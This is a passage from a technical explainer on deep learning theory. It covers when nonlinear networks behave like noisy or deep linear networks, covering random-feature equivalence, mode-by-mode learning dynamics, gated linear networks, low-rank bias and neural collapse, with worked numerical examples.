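With more hidden layers, you can apply the replacement to one layer after another, recalculating the constants for the size of the signal that each layer receives. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) defines an equivalent model in this way. If the constant parts are zero, the whole random network becomes

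(product of the scaled weight matrices) x + accumulated noise

which is a deep linear network with noise added.

For example, take two wide tanh layers whose weights have variance one over the number of inputs, and an input with a mean square of 1. The first layer's output has a mean square of 0.394, of which 0.027 is noise. The second layer has an average slope of 0.764, so it passes on 58 per cent of this noise (the slope squared), or 0.016, and adds 0.007 of its own. The total noise falls to about 0.023, but its share of the output's mean square rises from 7 to 9.5 per cent because the linear part shrinks faster.

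In *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) proved the equivalence of test errors for any fixed number of layers when only the output weights are trained (by ridge regression), the activation functions have no constant part, and the target is a noisy linear function of the network's own last hidden layer. They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for other targets and convex losses. Their simulations with d = 1,000 and two hidden layers agreed closely with the conjecture for both regression and classification.

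They also found that the test error can have two peaks as the number of examples m grows, one at m = d and one at m = n. More noise lowers the peak at m = d, because it acts like a penalty on the linear part, but raises the peak at m = n, where the network uses the noise to fit the data. Adding tanh layers reduced the noise and with it the peak at m = n. Adding layers with a nearly linear activation function, clipped only at large values, increased the noise and suppressed the peak at m = d.

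### When all the layers learn

*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) goes further, to networks that learn all their weights. It considers a teacher network with random Gaussian weights and a student with the same architecture. The student makes the best possible predictions by averaging over every setting of the weights, in proportion to each setting's probability given the data. Camilli and colleagues proved that the student's test error approaches that of an optimal student in a generalised linear model, which has a single layer of weights followed by a fixed output function. The proof removes the hidden layers one at a time, and each removal adds Gaussian noise to the targets.

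The theorem equates the lowest achievable errors in two separate learning problems, each with data from its own teacher, which is a narrower result than the title could suggest. It does not give the error of a linear model trained on the deep network's data, or show whether gradient descent reaches the optimum in either problem. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs and smooth, odd activation functions.

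The equivalence holds as long as the number of training examples, m, grows more slowly than the smallest layer size to the power 1.5, counting the input as a layer. This is partly because the targets are simple. A random deep teacher is close to a linear function plus noise, and with so few examples even an ideal student cannot learn the part that looks like noise. Camilli and colleagues conclude that theorists have to study much larger data sets to see what else deep networks do.

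### More data and more units

A quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, so a number of examples proportional to d is far too small to determine it. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) gives the precise limit for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the number of examples, m, lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and is not too close to either, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. With unlimited data, the same limit applies with the number of random units in place of m.

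*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where m and n both grow as d². The correlations between remainders are of order √n/d, which no longer vanishes, so the quadratic part of the activation function has to move from the noise into the model. For ReLU, this part has a mean square of 1/(4π), or 0.080, which leaves 0.011 as noise. Tanh is odd, so it has no quadratic part, and its whole remainder still counts as noise at this scale.

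Even with the quadratic term included, a Gaussian model can predict the wrong error. If the target depends on a single direction β·x, the fitted network contains a multiple of (β·x)² − 1, which has a skewed distribution. This doesn't affect squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, but it can affect other losses. In simulations with ReLU, d = 50 and 1,250 examples, the Gaussian prediction failed for such a target unless both the training and test losses were squared error. For a target with random quadratic and cubic coefficients, it was right in every case. Wen and colleagues corrected the model by adding a few non-Gaussian terms for the directions that matter, and proved that this works for a class of polynomial activation functions.

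They also review failures caused by structure in the inputs. If the inputs form clusters, for instance, modelling them as a single Gaussian with the same covariance can predict the wrong error. Other studies they cite found Gaussian models surprisingly accurate on real data, so you can't tell from the theory alone whether a particular data set is structured enough to make a Gaussian model fail.

### One large gradient step

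Training the first layer can end the equivalence even without more examples. Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network and then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on new data. They used the mean-field scaling, in which the network's output starts near zero, and a target that depends on one direction β.

The gradient is close to a rank-1 matrix, so the step mainly adds a multiple of one shared direction, partly aligned with β, to every unit's weight vector. If the step size stays fixed as the network grows, the weights move by only about 1/√d of their starting size, as in lazy training. The weight vectors remain nearly perpendicular and the equivalence still holds. Ba and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of such steps with an odd activation function. The first step already reduces the test error, but the network still cannot do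 better than the best linear predictor. In some of their experiments, the equivalence failed after longer training.

If the step size grows as √n instead, the weights move by an amount comparable to their starting size. The units now share a substantial component, their remainders are correlated, and the second layer can use those correlations. After the step, a unit computes approximately φ(κβ·x + ξ), where ξ comes from its original random weights and κ depends on its output weight. Averaging over many units with the same κ removes ξ and leaves a nonlinear function of β·x.

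For the error function erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, the average at κ = √3 is exactly erf(β·x). A network of erf units can therefore learn the target erf(β·x) after one large step, and its test error falls in proportion to d/m once there are enough examples per dimension. When both the units and the target use tanh, the network also predicts better than the best linear predictor after one large step. Other combinations of units and target may need more steps.

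### Testing the replacement on a hidden layer

You can check whether the replacement works for a given layer, random or trained, without any of these theorems.

1. Record each unit's values z before the activation function, over a large sample of inputs. Subtract each unit's mean from z, fit a straight line to φ as a function of the centred z, and take the mean square of what is left as μ_*².
2. Build the substitute layer from the fitted lines, adding independent Gaussian noise of variance μ_*² to each unit. Draw new noise for every example, including the test examples.
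3. Fit output weights by ridge regression on the real layer and on the substitute, with the same penalty and the same training examples. Use examples that played no part in training the layer itself.
4. Compare the test errors, averaged over several draws of the noise and, for a random layer, of the weights. Include a linear regression on the raw inputs as a baseline.

If the real layer has a clearly lower error than both the substitute and the baseline, the output weights are using nonlinear features that the noisy linear model lacks. If the errors match, the test needs repeating with more examples before the layer is treated as linear, because a quadratic part may be learnable only from a larger sample.

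## Checking whether the order and timing of learning carry over

Two random networks with matching statistics can still learn differently. To find out whether a nonlinear network learns the modes in the order and at the times the linear theory predicts, you have to train it and measure the modes during training. A nonlinear network has no product matrix that gives the mode strengths, so Saxe and colleagues used its outputs. They computed C_f, the average product of the network's output and its input, and took the diagonal entries of UᵀC_fV. For a linear network with white inputs, these entries equal the mode strengths.

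### A tanh network on the tree task

Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on the tree-structured task from their linear simulations. They plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to the 31st, against the formula for a two-layer linear network with u_0 = 0.000001. The formula approximated the tanh curves reasonably well. Modes tended to reach half strength later than predicted, as in the linear simulations, and here Saxe and colleagues attributed part of the delay to the flattening of tanh.

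A model with one tanh unit, f(x) = b·tanh(ax), shows how large the effect of flattening can be. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1 and the target is sx. If b starts equal to sinh a, it stays equal, and the strength u = b·tanh a follows

τ du/dt = (s − u)(1 − 1/c⁴), with c = (u + √(u² + 4))/2

For small u the second factor is about 2u, which gives the logistic equation again. But it never exceeds 1, while the factor 2u in the linear model keeps growing with u. With τ = 1 and u_0 = 0.001, the half-learning times are:

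| | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| Tanh | 1.51 | 2.32 | 3.84 |

The tanh network learns the modes in the predicted order, but it learns each one 0.4 to 0.5 time units later than predicted. This delay is 45 per cent of the predicted time for the strongest mode and 11 per cent for the weakest. The delay is smaller in a wider network because each neuron carries less of the mode and stays closer to the range where tanh is nearly linear.

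They are right to caution that the agreement probably depends on the problem, because the tree task favoured agreement. Its inputs are orthogonal, and any set of targets on orthogonal inputs is a linear function of them, so the linear network could fit everything that the tanh network could. The experiment could still reveal a difference in timing.

### Early training in many dimensions

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that early in training, a two-layer network makes nearly the same predictions as a simple model trained alongside it, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The result holds for any bounded target and for common activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, with starting weights chosen so that the network's output is exactly zero. If the output weights are trained too, the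 simple model also needs a term that depends on the length of the input vector.

The theorem requires many input dimensions, with no direction dominating. The width and the number of examples must both exceed the input dimension d by a small power of d, and some activation functions need a width above d². The match lasts for a number of steps proportional to d log d divided by the step size. If the inputs vary about equally in all directions, the simple model comes close to its best fit in that time.

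The match occurs because two random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to zero. The neural tangent kernel of the random network is a smooth function of this cosine, and near zero its constant and linear terms dominate.

This argument fails if the inputs have only two dimensions. In the XOR task, the four inputs are (±1, ±1) and the target is x_1x_2. The simple model cannot learn any of it, because the target is uncorrelated with both coordinates, averages zero, and is unrelated to the input's length. But a very wide ReLU network in lazy training, with equal step sizes in both layers, initially learns x_1x_2 at 68 per cent of its initial speed on x_1. With 100 coordinates of ±1 instead of two, the figure is about 1 per cent, and the network looks linear for a long time.

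Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on a 256-unit network that used the error function as its activation, with d = 50 and 20,000 training examples. The network's loss was indistinguishable from the linear model's for the first 1,000 steps. By then the linear model had reached its optimum, but the network kept improving. In a second test, the target depended on the length of the input, and a model without the length term fitted the ReLU network's learning curve much worse than a model with it.

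We can infer little from this result about the staged learning of modes, because the comparison model has only one layer of weights. With white inputs, such a model learns all its modes at the same pace, which a deep linear network does only in lazy training. So even if a network is linear early in training, it doesn't necessarily follow the sigmoid formula.

### ReLU networks on symmetric data

The match is closer for rich training. Since ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, a two-layer ReLU network without biases computes a linear function plus an even function, which gives the same output for x and −x. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, found that the even part vanishes throughout training if the network has one output and small starting weights, and if, for every x in the data, the data also contain −x with the opposite target.

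Each hidden unit is then active on half the data, and by symmetry that half has the same average input-output correlation as the whole. The unit therefore receives half the gradient it would receive in a linear network. The weights soon align along one direction, as they do in the linear case. In a wide network, the units with positive output weights have about the same total squared weight as those with negative ones, which makes the even parts cancel. If the ReLU network's weights start √2 times larger than the linear network's, then

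f_ReLU(x, t) = f_linear(x, t/2)

A mode with s = 1 and u_0 = 0.001 reaches half strength at time 6.91 in a ReLU network, compared with 3.45 in a linear network. The ReLU network learns at ½ the linear network's speed, and a leaky ReLU network with slope α below zero learns at (1 + α)/2 of it. The proof assumes exact alignment and exact balance between positive and negative output weights. In simulations that started from ordinary small random weights, the weights of the two networks still agreed to within 0.3 per cent after rescaling.

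Two data points are enough to break the symmetry. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, with targets 1 and 0. The linear network learns a slope of ½ and stops at a loss of 0.125, half its starting value. The ReLU network uses the units that are active at 1, leaves the others near zero, and reaches a loss of zero. But the strength along the data's only mode is the same in both networks, up to the small starting weights. It follows τ du/dt = 2u(½ − u), without the usual slowdown for ReLU. If we compared only mode strengths, the networks would appear to match perfectly despite their different final losses.

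A slight asymmetry in the data can take a long time to affect training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on six points, one of them moved by a distance δ from its symmetric position. The network first followed the learning curve of a linear network to a nearly linear solution. It stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ before moving to a nonlinear solution, or indefinitely when δ = 0.

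The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, because a three-layer ReLU network without biases can learn some nonlinear odd functions. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, for linear targets on symmetric inputs, deep ReLU networks reach a form in which they follow the deep linear equations up to constants.

They also expected that biases might make ReLU networks behave in more complicated ways. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) instead found, in experiments with rich training, that ReLU networks with biases followed linear models more closely than those without. On nonlinear problems, they matched linear networks early in training. The effect also appeared in image classification. Leaving out biases helps the proof, but practical networks may behave linearly at first even with them.

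### Different drops in the loss

On other data, a ReLU network can behave like several linear networks trained side by side. Zhang and colleagues showed that with orthogonal inputs and one output, it behaves like two linear networks, one trained on the examples with positive targets and the other on those with negative targets.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the targets are 2 and −1, and the loss is summed over the two examples. A linear network has a single mode, with s = √5, so it learns both examples in a single drop in the loss, which is half complete at t = 1.72 if u_0 = 0.001. In the ReLU network, units with positive output weights turn towards the first input and units with negative output weights turn towards the second. If each group also starts at 0.001, the first is half learned at t = 1.90 and the second at t = 3.45, the same times as for modes with s = 2 and s = 1.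 Starting from smaller weights separates the two drops further.

Both networks move from saddle to saddle, but at each drop in the loss the linear network learns a mode of the whole data set, while the ReLU network learns a group of examples that share active units. Zhang and colleagues found the same on an XOR task, where the ReLU network's loss curve overlapped with those of four linear networks, each trained on one of the four points. A staircase in a ReLU network's loss curve is therefore weak evidence that it is learning the modes of C one by one.

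### Fixing the gates in advance

Gated deep linear networks turn this observation into a general method. Each unit or connection has a gate that is either open or closed for each example, and everything else is linear. A set of units that share a gating pattern forms a pathway. Each pathway trains like a deep linear network on its own data set, with the correlation matrix

C_p = average of g_p y xᵀ

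where g_p is 1 if pathway p is open for that example and 0 otherwise. Because the outputs of the pathways add up, each one learns whatever error the others leave. If the correlation matrices share the same singular directions and the weights align with them, each mode reduces to a few numbers per pathway, as in an ordinary deep linear network.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, used this to model ReLU networks. Their first task has four inputs. The first two coordinates form the XOR task, and the third is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes whenever Δ is above zero. They considered two gating patterns:

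- Two pathways, one for each class. The XOR coordinates cancel within each class, so every pathway has a correlation of length Δ/2.
- Four pathways, one for each input. Every pathway has a correlation of length √(2 + Δ²)/4.

The length sets the rate of early growth, so which pattern grows faster changes at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82, where the two lengths are equal. Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units at several values of Δ, and the loss curves closely followed those of the faster gated network. At Δ = 0.5, for example, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear solution although a linear one exists. An ordinary linear network fits this task for any positive Δ, so it does not predict the switch.

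In their main task, the network receives an object and one of three contexts and has to produce the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and some in only one. A gated network with four pathways matched the ReLU network's loss, its sampled outputs and the relative positions of its hidden representations. One pathway was open for every example, and each of the other three was open in two of the three contexts. A network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. When the task had four or five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was open in all but one of them.

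The match was less close with a second hidden layer. The weights aligned at different times in different runs, so Jarvis and colleagues compared typical curves from 100 runs of each network. The pathways still appeared in stages, the shared one at around epoch 500 and the context pathways at around epoch 12,000.

The gated network requires you to specify in advance which pathways are open for every example. In the one-hidden-layer tasks these gates are fixed from the start, whereas a ReLU network's gates depend on the weights it learns. You can always build an exact gated counterpart of a ReLU network by copying its on-off pattern at every step, but this doesn't explain anything. The method is useful when a few pathways suffice. Jarvis and colleagues chose the patterns from the structure of each task and also recovered them by clustering the activity of a ReLU network. Since clustering explains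 a run that has already happened, predicting a new one requires a list of plausible gating patterns and the assumption that the network will end up with the one that learns fastest.

### What the linear model leaves out

A deep linear network cannot learn features that are uncorrelated with the inputs. In the pure XOR task, for example, C is zero, so the network's small starting weights only shrink. A linear network also doesn't form the specialised groups of units seen in the orthogonal example, because its small weights all align with the same mode.

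Accuracy can rise, fall and then recover during training in deep linear networks as well as nonlinear ones. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found this pattern in ReLU networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and linear networks with two or three layers. It appears when the starting weights are small enough, though not on every task. A single matrix trained directly on MNIST did not show it.

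In a wide two-layer linear network, the strength of a mode early in training grows in proportion to sinh(2st/τ), where s is the mode's final strength. At first, each mode's strength is proportional to s, so the network's input-output map is tiny but has the same shape as the final one and can already classify well. The strongest mode then outgrows the rest.

Suppose an input belongs to class B, and the fully learned modes contribute these scores:

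| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode with s = 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mode with s = 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The network classifies this input correctly as long as the ratio of the second mode's strength to the first's is at least a third of its final value. With τ = 1 and u_0 = 0.001, the ratio falls below this threshold at t = 0.44, when the strongest mode has reached less than 1 per cent of its final strength and the loss has hardly changed. The network then wrongly puts the input in class A until the ratio rises above the threshold again at about t = 1.73.

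Gusev and colleagues proved that a linear network's accuracy on a simple synthetic task can approach 100 per cent, fall to 0 and then return to 100 per cent permanently. When the accuracy of a ReLU network on MNIST was at its lowest, fewer hidden units contributed to the differences between classes, and the network predicted fewer classes. This resembles the dominance of one mode, although Gusev and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism is the same. The linear model can therefore reproduce the fall in accuracy, which you would miss in either network if you compared only the loss curves.

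### How long a network remembers its starting weights

A match at random initialisation can affect the trained network only if training preserves some trace of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured one such trace. They trained ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes and checked how much test accuracy varied with that size.

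For a nine-layer network, a batch size of 128 and 300 epochs (passes through the data), they found:

| Training method | Gap between best and worst test accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Gradient descent, starting step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Gradient descent, starting step size 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, starting step size 0.001 | 4.3 |

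Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. In the first row, every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs hardly changed this gap. A well-tuned recipe with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed it and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy.

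The effect of initialisation fades in linear networks for similar reasons, since finite steps and weight decay both reduce the imbalance between layers that gradient flow preserves. For their ResNets, Das and colleagues propose measuring the effect of finite steps by the sum of η² over all steps divided by the batch size, and the effect of weight decay by the weight decay coefficient multiplied by the sum of η, where η is the learning rate. The third row of the table involves roughly 100,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.005, so the second measure reaches about 5. That much weight decay would shrink the imbalance in a linear network more than 10,000-fold.

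The ResNets in this experiment use batch normalisation, which cancels the size of the weights before it. Larger starting weights therefore leave most of the initial function unchanged, but they make each training step smaller relative to the weights. The lasting effect of initialisation may mostly reflect how lazily the network trained, rather than its initial signal statistics.

Das and colleagues did not compare linear with nonlinear networks, so any conclusion about a match is an inference. I expect an initial match to matter longest under gradient descent with small steps and no weight decay. But even then, the linear and ReLU networks in the orthogonal example can start from the same small weights, follow gradient flow exactly and still learn in different stages.

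### Finding when the curves part

1. Compute C from the training data and take its singular value decomposition.
2. Build a linear and a nonlinear network of the same shape and give them the same random starting weights. For a two-layer ReLU network, multiply its weights by √2 so that its linear part starts at a similar size. Train both on full batches with the same loss and step size, and repeat with several random starts.
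3. At regular intervals, compute UᵀC_fV for both networks on the same inputs. If the inputs are correlated, the diagonal entries are no longer the mode strengths, but you can still compare the networks because you measure both in the same way.
4. Fit each network's outputs with a linear function of the inputs and record the mean square of the remainder. In the example with targets 1 and 0, this is the only one of these measurements that separates the networks. Hu and colleagues made a similar split for networks with four hidden layers trained to tell cats from horses. They divided the test errors into a part in the 192-dimensional space spanned by the inputs and a part outside it. Up to about 1,000 steps the losses were almost identical to the linear model's, and then the networks began to make progress on the second part.
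5. Stretch the time axis of the nonlinear run by one factor, chosen to match the strongest mode. A two-layer ReLU network on symmetric data should need a factor of ½. If the other modes then match too, the timing carries over. If every mode needs its own factor, only the order does.
6. Record the first time at which a mode differs by more than the spread between linear runs from different starts, or the remainder exceeds a share you chose beforehand, such as 5 per cent of the mean square output. Note how much of the total fall in the loss the nonlinear network has completed by then. A match that covers 90 per cent of the fall is far more useful than one that ends on the first plateau.
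7. Plot accuracy as well as loss for classification tasks, and continue well past the last plateau. In the six-point example, making δ ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. Then repeat the nonlinear run with the batch size, optimiser and weight decay you intend to use, since the match may depend on the small steps of the first comparison.

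## Checking whether low rank carries over after training

A deep linear network trained from small weights often ends with a low-rank map when the data leave part of the map undetermined. A nonlinear network has no product matrix, so researchers usually check for low rank in each weight matrix, in the features (the values of a layer's hidden units over many inputs) or in the features' Gram matrix. Whether they find it depends on which of these they measure and on whether training includes weight decay.

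### Rank at zero training error

Huh and colleagues found that the random networks they sampled had lower rank at greater depth. They also trained networks on a regression task until the training error was zero, and again measured the effective rank of the matrix of cosines between the last hidden layer's features. Training moved the effective rank towards that of the task, but deeper networks still ended with a lower rank. Networks of depth 4 and 8 predicted held-out data better than shallower or deeper ones. The effective rank also fell as depth increased from 2 to 16 layers in linear networks and in networks with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, SELU or sine activations.

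Deeper linear networks ended at a lower rank whether they were trained with stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam, L-BFGS (which estimates curvature) or CMA-ES (an evolutionary search), and all five optimisers reached zero training loss. The CMA-ES result is the most informative because the linear theory attributes low rank to the way each layer's gradient depends on the other layers, and CMA-ES uses no gradients. Huh and colleagues therefore conjecture that low-rank solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in a deeper network.

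Deep networks also start at a lower rank, which could explain the result without any such preference. To control for this, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of 32-by-32 matrices on a task of rank 24 for 4,000 epochs, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. They then repeated the runs, starting every network from the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer network. The shallow networks still tended to end at a higher rank than the deep ones, so a low-rank start alone does not keep the final rank low.

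The control is weaker evidence for the deep networks, because the deepest ones never reached zero training loss. Their rank may be low partly because they had not yet learned some modes. A search over learning rates, momentum and schedules did not fix this. Even at the best learning rate, the loss of one very deep network stayed at about 0.08 from epoch 3,000 to epoch 10,000. Huh and colleagues attribute this to the preference for low rank, but a network stuck near a saddle would produce the same loss curve. Starting a 32-layer network from orthogonal weights, which have full rank and train well at any depth, would help distinguish the two explanations.

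The same doubt applies to their experiment that trained ReLU networks of width 64 to learn linear maps of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted every map, while the training loss of deep ones grew with both depth and the rank of the map. The deepest had about 60 layers, and plain ReLU networks are hard to train anyway when they are nearly as deep as they are wide.

### Inserting linear layers into a nonlinear network

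Deeper nonlinear networks can also represent more functions, which makes it harder to compare networks of different depths. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each linear operation in a convolutional network with several in a row, with no activation function between them. The expanded network can represent exactly the same functions as the original, so only its training can differ.

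They started from a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, was:

| Operations per original layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

The Gram matrix of the expanded network had more singular values near zero, and the network overfitted less, but these results don't show that the lower rank caused the improvement. Penalising the effective rank directly raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points, and so did initialising the network at low rank. Penalising the nuclear norm raised it by 1.1 points. Extra linear layers also change how fast the network learns each direction, which a penalty on the final weights doesn't reproduce.

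The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Doubling the linear operations added 1.8 points to the eight-layer AlexNet, 0.9 to ResNet-10 and 0.4 to ResNet-18. Huh and colleagues report in their main text that the change harmed ResNet-34 and deeper networks, but in a table caption they say only that it brought no noticeable improvement. They give no figures for these networks. They suggest that adding too many layers makes the rank too low. On regression tasks, they found that depth reduced the test error when the target had low rank and increased it when the target had high rank.

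During CIFAR-100 training, the effective rank of individual weight matrices first fell and then rose, with or without the extra layers. Huh and colleagues describe this as unexpected and say that earlier theory, which assumed balanced starting weights and very small steps, did not explain it. The product matrix in the three-layer example with singular values 4, 2 and 1 shows the same pattern, though. Its effective rank (with the exponential) starts at 3 because all the modes are equally weak, falls to about 1, and then rises to 2.6. This is only an analogy, since the example concerns a whole linear map and not one layer of a convolutional network with ordinary starting weights.

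### ReLU networks that don't minimise rank

A small counterexample shows that training a ReLU network does not always find the lowest rank available. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. The input vectors have length 1 and are between 90 and 180 degrees apart. The target vectors also have length 1 and do not lie on the same line through the origin.

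The network can fit these data with a first weight matrix of rank 1. The two hidden units can have opposite weight vectors, so that each is active on one input and inactive on the other, and the output weights then produce the two targets. But Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first matrix has rank 2. Once a unit is active only on the first input, its weight vector can change only along that input's direction, so it ends up pointing almost exactly that way. The other unit's weight vector aligns with the second input in the same way. Since the inputs are not opposite, the weight vectors are not opposite either, and the matrix has rank 2.

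They also trained 288 such networks on inputs about 90.6 degrees apart. In all 79 runs that fitted the data, the stable rank of both matrices stayed far from 1. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. This result depends on the angle between the inputs. If the two units end with weight vectors of equal length pointing at inputs separated by an angle θ, the stable rank of the first matrix is 2/(1 + |cos θ|), which is 1.98 for this experiment but 1.33 at 120 degrees and 1.01 at 170 degrees.

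The example rules out the general claim that ReLU training minimises the rank of the weights. The same claim about linear networks also has counterexamples. The example does not show a linear network succeeding where a ReLU network fails, because a linear network needs rank 2 to fit the same data.

### When theory does predict low rank

The positive results need extra assumptions, and some rely on part of the network being linear. *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) considers a ReLU network that ends in several linear layers and has a single output, so the last layer is a single row and has rank 1. For adjacent linear layers with weights W_1 and W_2, training preserves the difference W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ, as in a deep linear network. If the weights keep growing, as they do under the logistic loss on data the network can separate, this difference becomes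 negligible relative to the weights and the other linear layers approach rank 1 too.

The proof assumes gradient flow and weights that eventually stop changing sign. Le and Jegelka also showed that the proof does not extend to the ReLU layers, because these generally preserve the off-diagonal entries of this difference only for pairs of units with the same activity on every example.

Timor and colleagues proved a result for ReLU layers too, but it concerns the solution with the smallest total squared weights. Suppose a three-layer network with one output can fit the data with a Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squared weights) of at most 4 in each layer. In the smallest-norm solution with 30 layers, the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm averages at least 4^(−0.1), or about 0.87. The ratio is 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. The proof compares this solution with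 one that computes the answer in three layers and passes a single number through the other 27. A low average rank therefore doesn't rule out a high rank in the few layers that do most of the computation.

Weight decay encourages such small-norm solutions, although it does not guarantee that training finds the smallest. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also limits rank more directly. Where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, the penalty's gradient cancels that of the original loss, so each weight matrix is proportional to the original loss's gradient with respect to that matrix. Each example contributes a term of rank at most 1 to this gradient. If a layer maps all the examples of each class to one point, K classes contribute only K distinct terms, so every later weight matrix has rank at most K.

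In practice the points only cluster. Zangrando and colleagues proved that the distance from a weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most a constant times the variation within the clusters, divided by the weight decay coefficient. With very weak weight decay, the bound allows almost any rank. The constant also depends on the trained network. The proof assumes a smooth loss and smooth activations, so it does not strictly cover ReLU.

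### Neural collapse from two matrices

The clustering this argument needs occurs in trained classifiers, and Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 as neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer's features become nearly identical for all examples of a class. After subtracting the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each class's output weights point in the same direction as its average.

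The standard explanation uses a two-layer linear network. The unconstrained feature model assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any features, so it treats the matrix H of last-layer features as freely adjustable. With output weights W and squared error, training minimises

½‖Y − WH‖² + ½β(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where each column of Y has a 1 in the row for that example's class and zeros elsewhere. This is the loss of a two-layer linear network with weight decay, in which H is the first weight matrix and every training example has its own input unit.

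With m examples in each of K classes, Y has K equal singular values of √m. In a two-layer linear network, weight decay reduces a mode's strength from s to s − β, so every mode ends at √m − β. Each class has its own mode, and the two layers split each mode's strength equally. All the examples of a class therefore get the same feature vector, and the output weights for the class are parallel to it. The vectors of different classes are perpendicular and equally long, and subtracting their average gives the equal angles of neural collapse.

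The derivation is clean, but it leaves out the inputs and the earlier layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise the model for this reason in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. The derivation shows that collapse is the best arrangement of the features, but not how a network with particular inputs reaches it.

### Does low rank support collapse or undermine it?

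Adding more matrices after the free features changes the answer. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) analyses this deeper model with linear layers and the cross-entropy loss. If N matrices, including H, share a mode of strength s equally, its weight decay penalty is proportional to s^(2/N). With two matrices, the total penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths. With many matrices, it is nearly proportional to the number of modes, so solutions with fewer modes tend to have a lower penalty.

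Take ten classes. A collapsed solution gives the correct class a score one unit above every other class, which takes nine modes of strength 1. Another solution divides the classes into five pairs and uses one mode of strength 2 to separate each pair. The correct class then scores two units above its partner and one unit above the rest, so this solution fits the data at least as well. The relative penalties are:

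| Matrices, including the features | Collapse | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 |

Collapse has the lower penalty only with two matrices. Using the paired solution, Garrod and Keating proved that collapse is not optimal with three matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. In very deep models, two modes are enough for any number of classes, because the classes can be spaced around a circle. Garrod and Keating also proved a similar result for ReLU layers, under an assumption about how ReLU changes the average feature. It applies, for example, with ten classes and at least six matrices. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert had already found solutions with lower rank and lower loss than collapse in ReLU models with squared error.

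Networks still collapse in practice, and Garrod and Keating offer a partial explanation. When weight decay is weak, the loss at some collapsed solutions has zero slope and doesn't curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. Collapsed solutions also become relatively more common in wide networks. The dimension of the set of weights that produce collapse grows faster with width than the corresponding dimension for a lower-rank solution, with a limiting ratio of 9 to 5 in the ten-class example. In simulations, collapse became more likely as width increased and tended to become more likely as weight decay weakened. The dimension count is only a heuristic, since the number of solutions doesn't determine how often training reaches them.

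They also attached three linear layers to a ResNet-20 and penalised its features directly. The trained networks reached a lower loss than any collapsed solution and had only four singular values above 10^(−6) on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary weight decay of 0.01 again ended at low rank without the symmetric arrangement of classes.

These findings are compatible with those of Zangrando and colleagues, because the two papers concern different parts of neural collapse. The rank bound of Zangrando and colleagues uses only the fact that all examples of a class have identical features, which is still true in the paired solution. Low-rank bias supports this collapse within classes but, once there are enough layers and classes, works against equal spacing between them.

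### Compression from layer to layer

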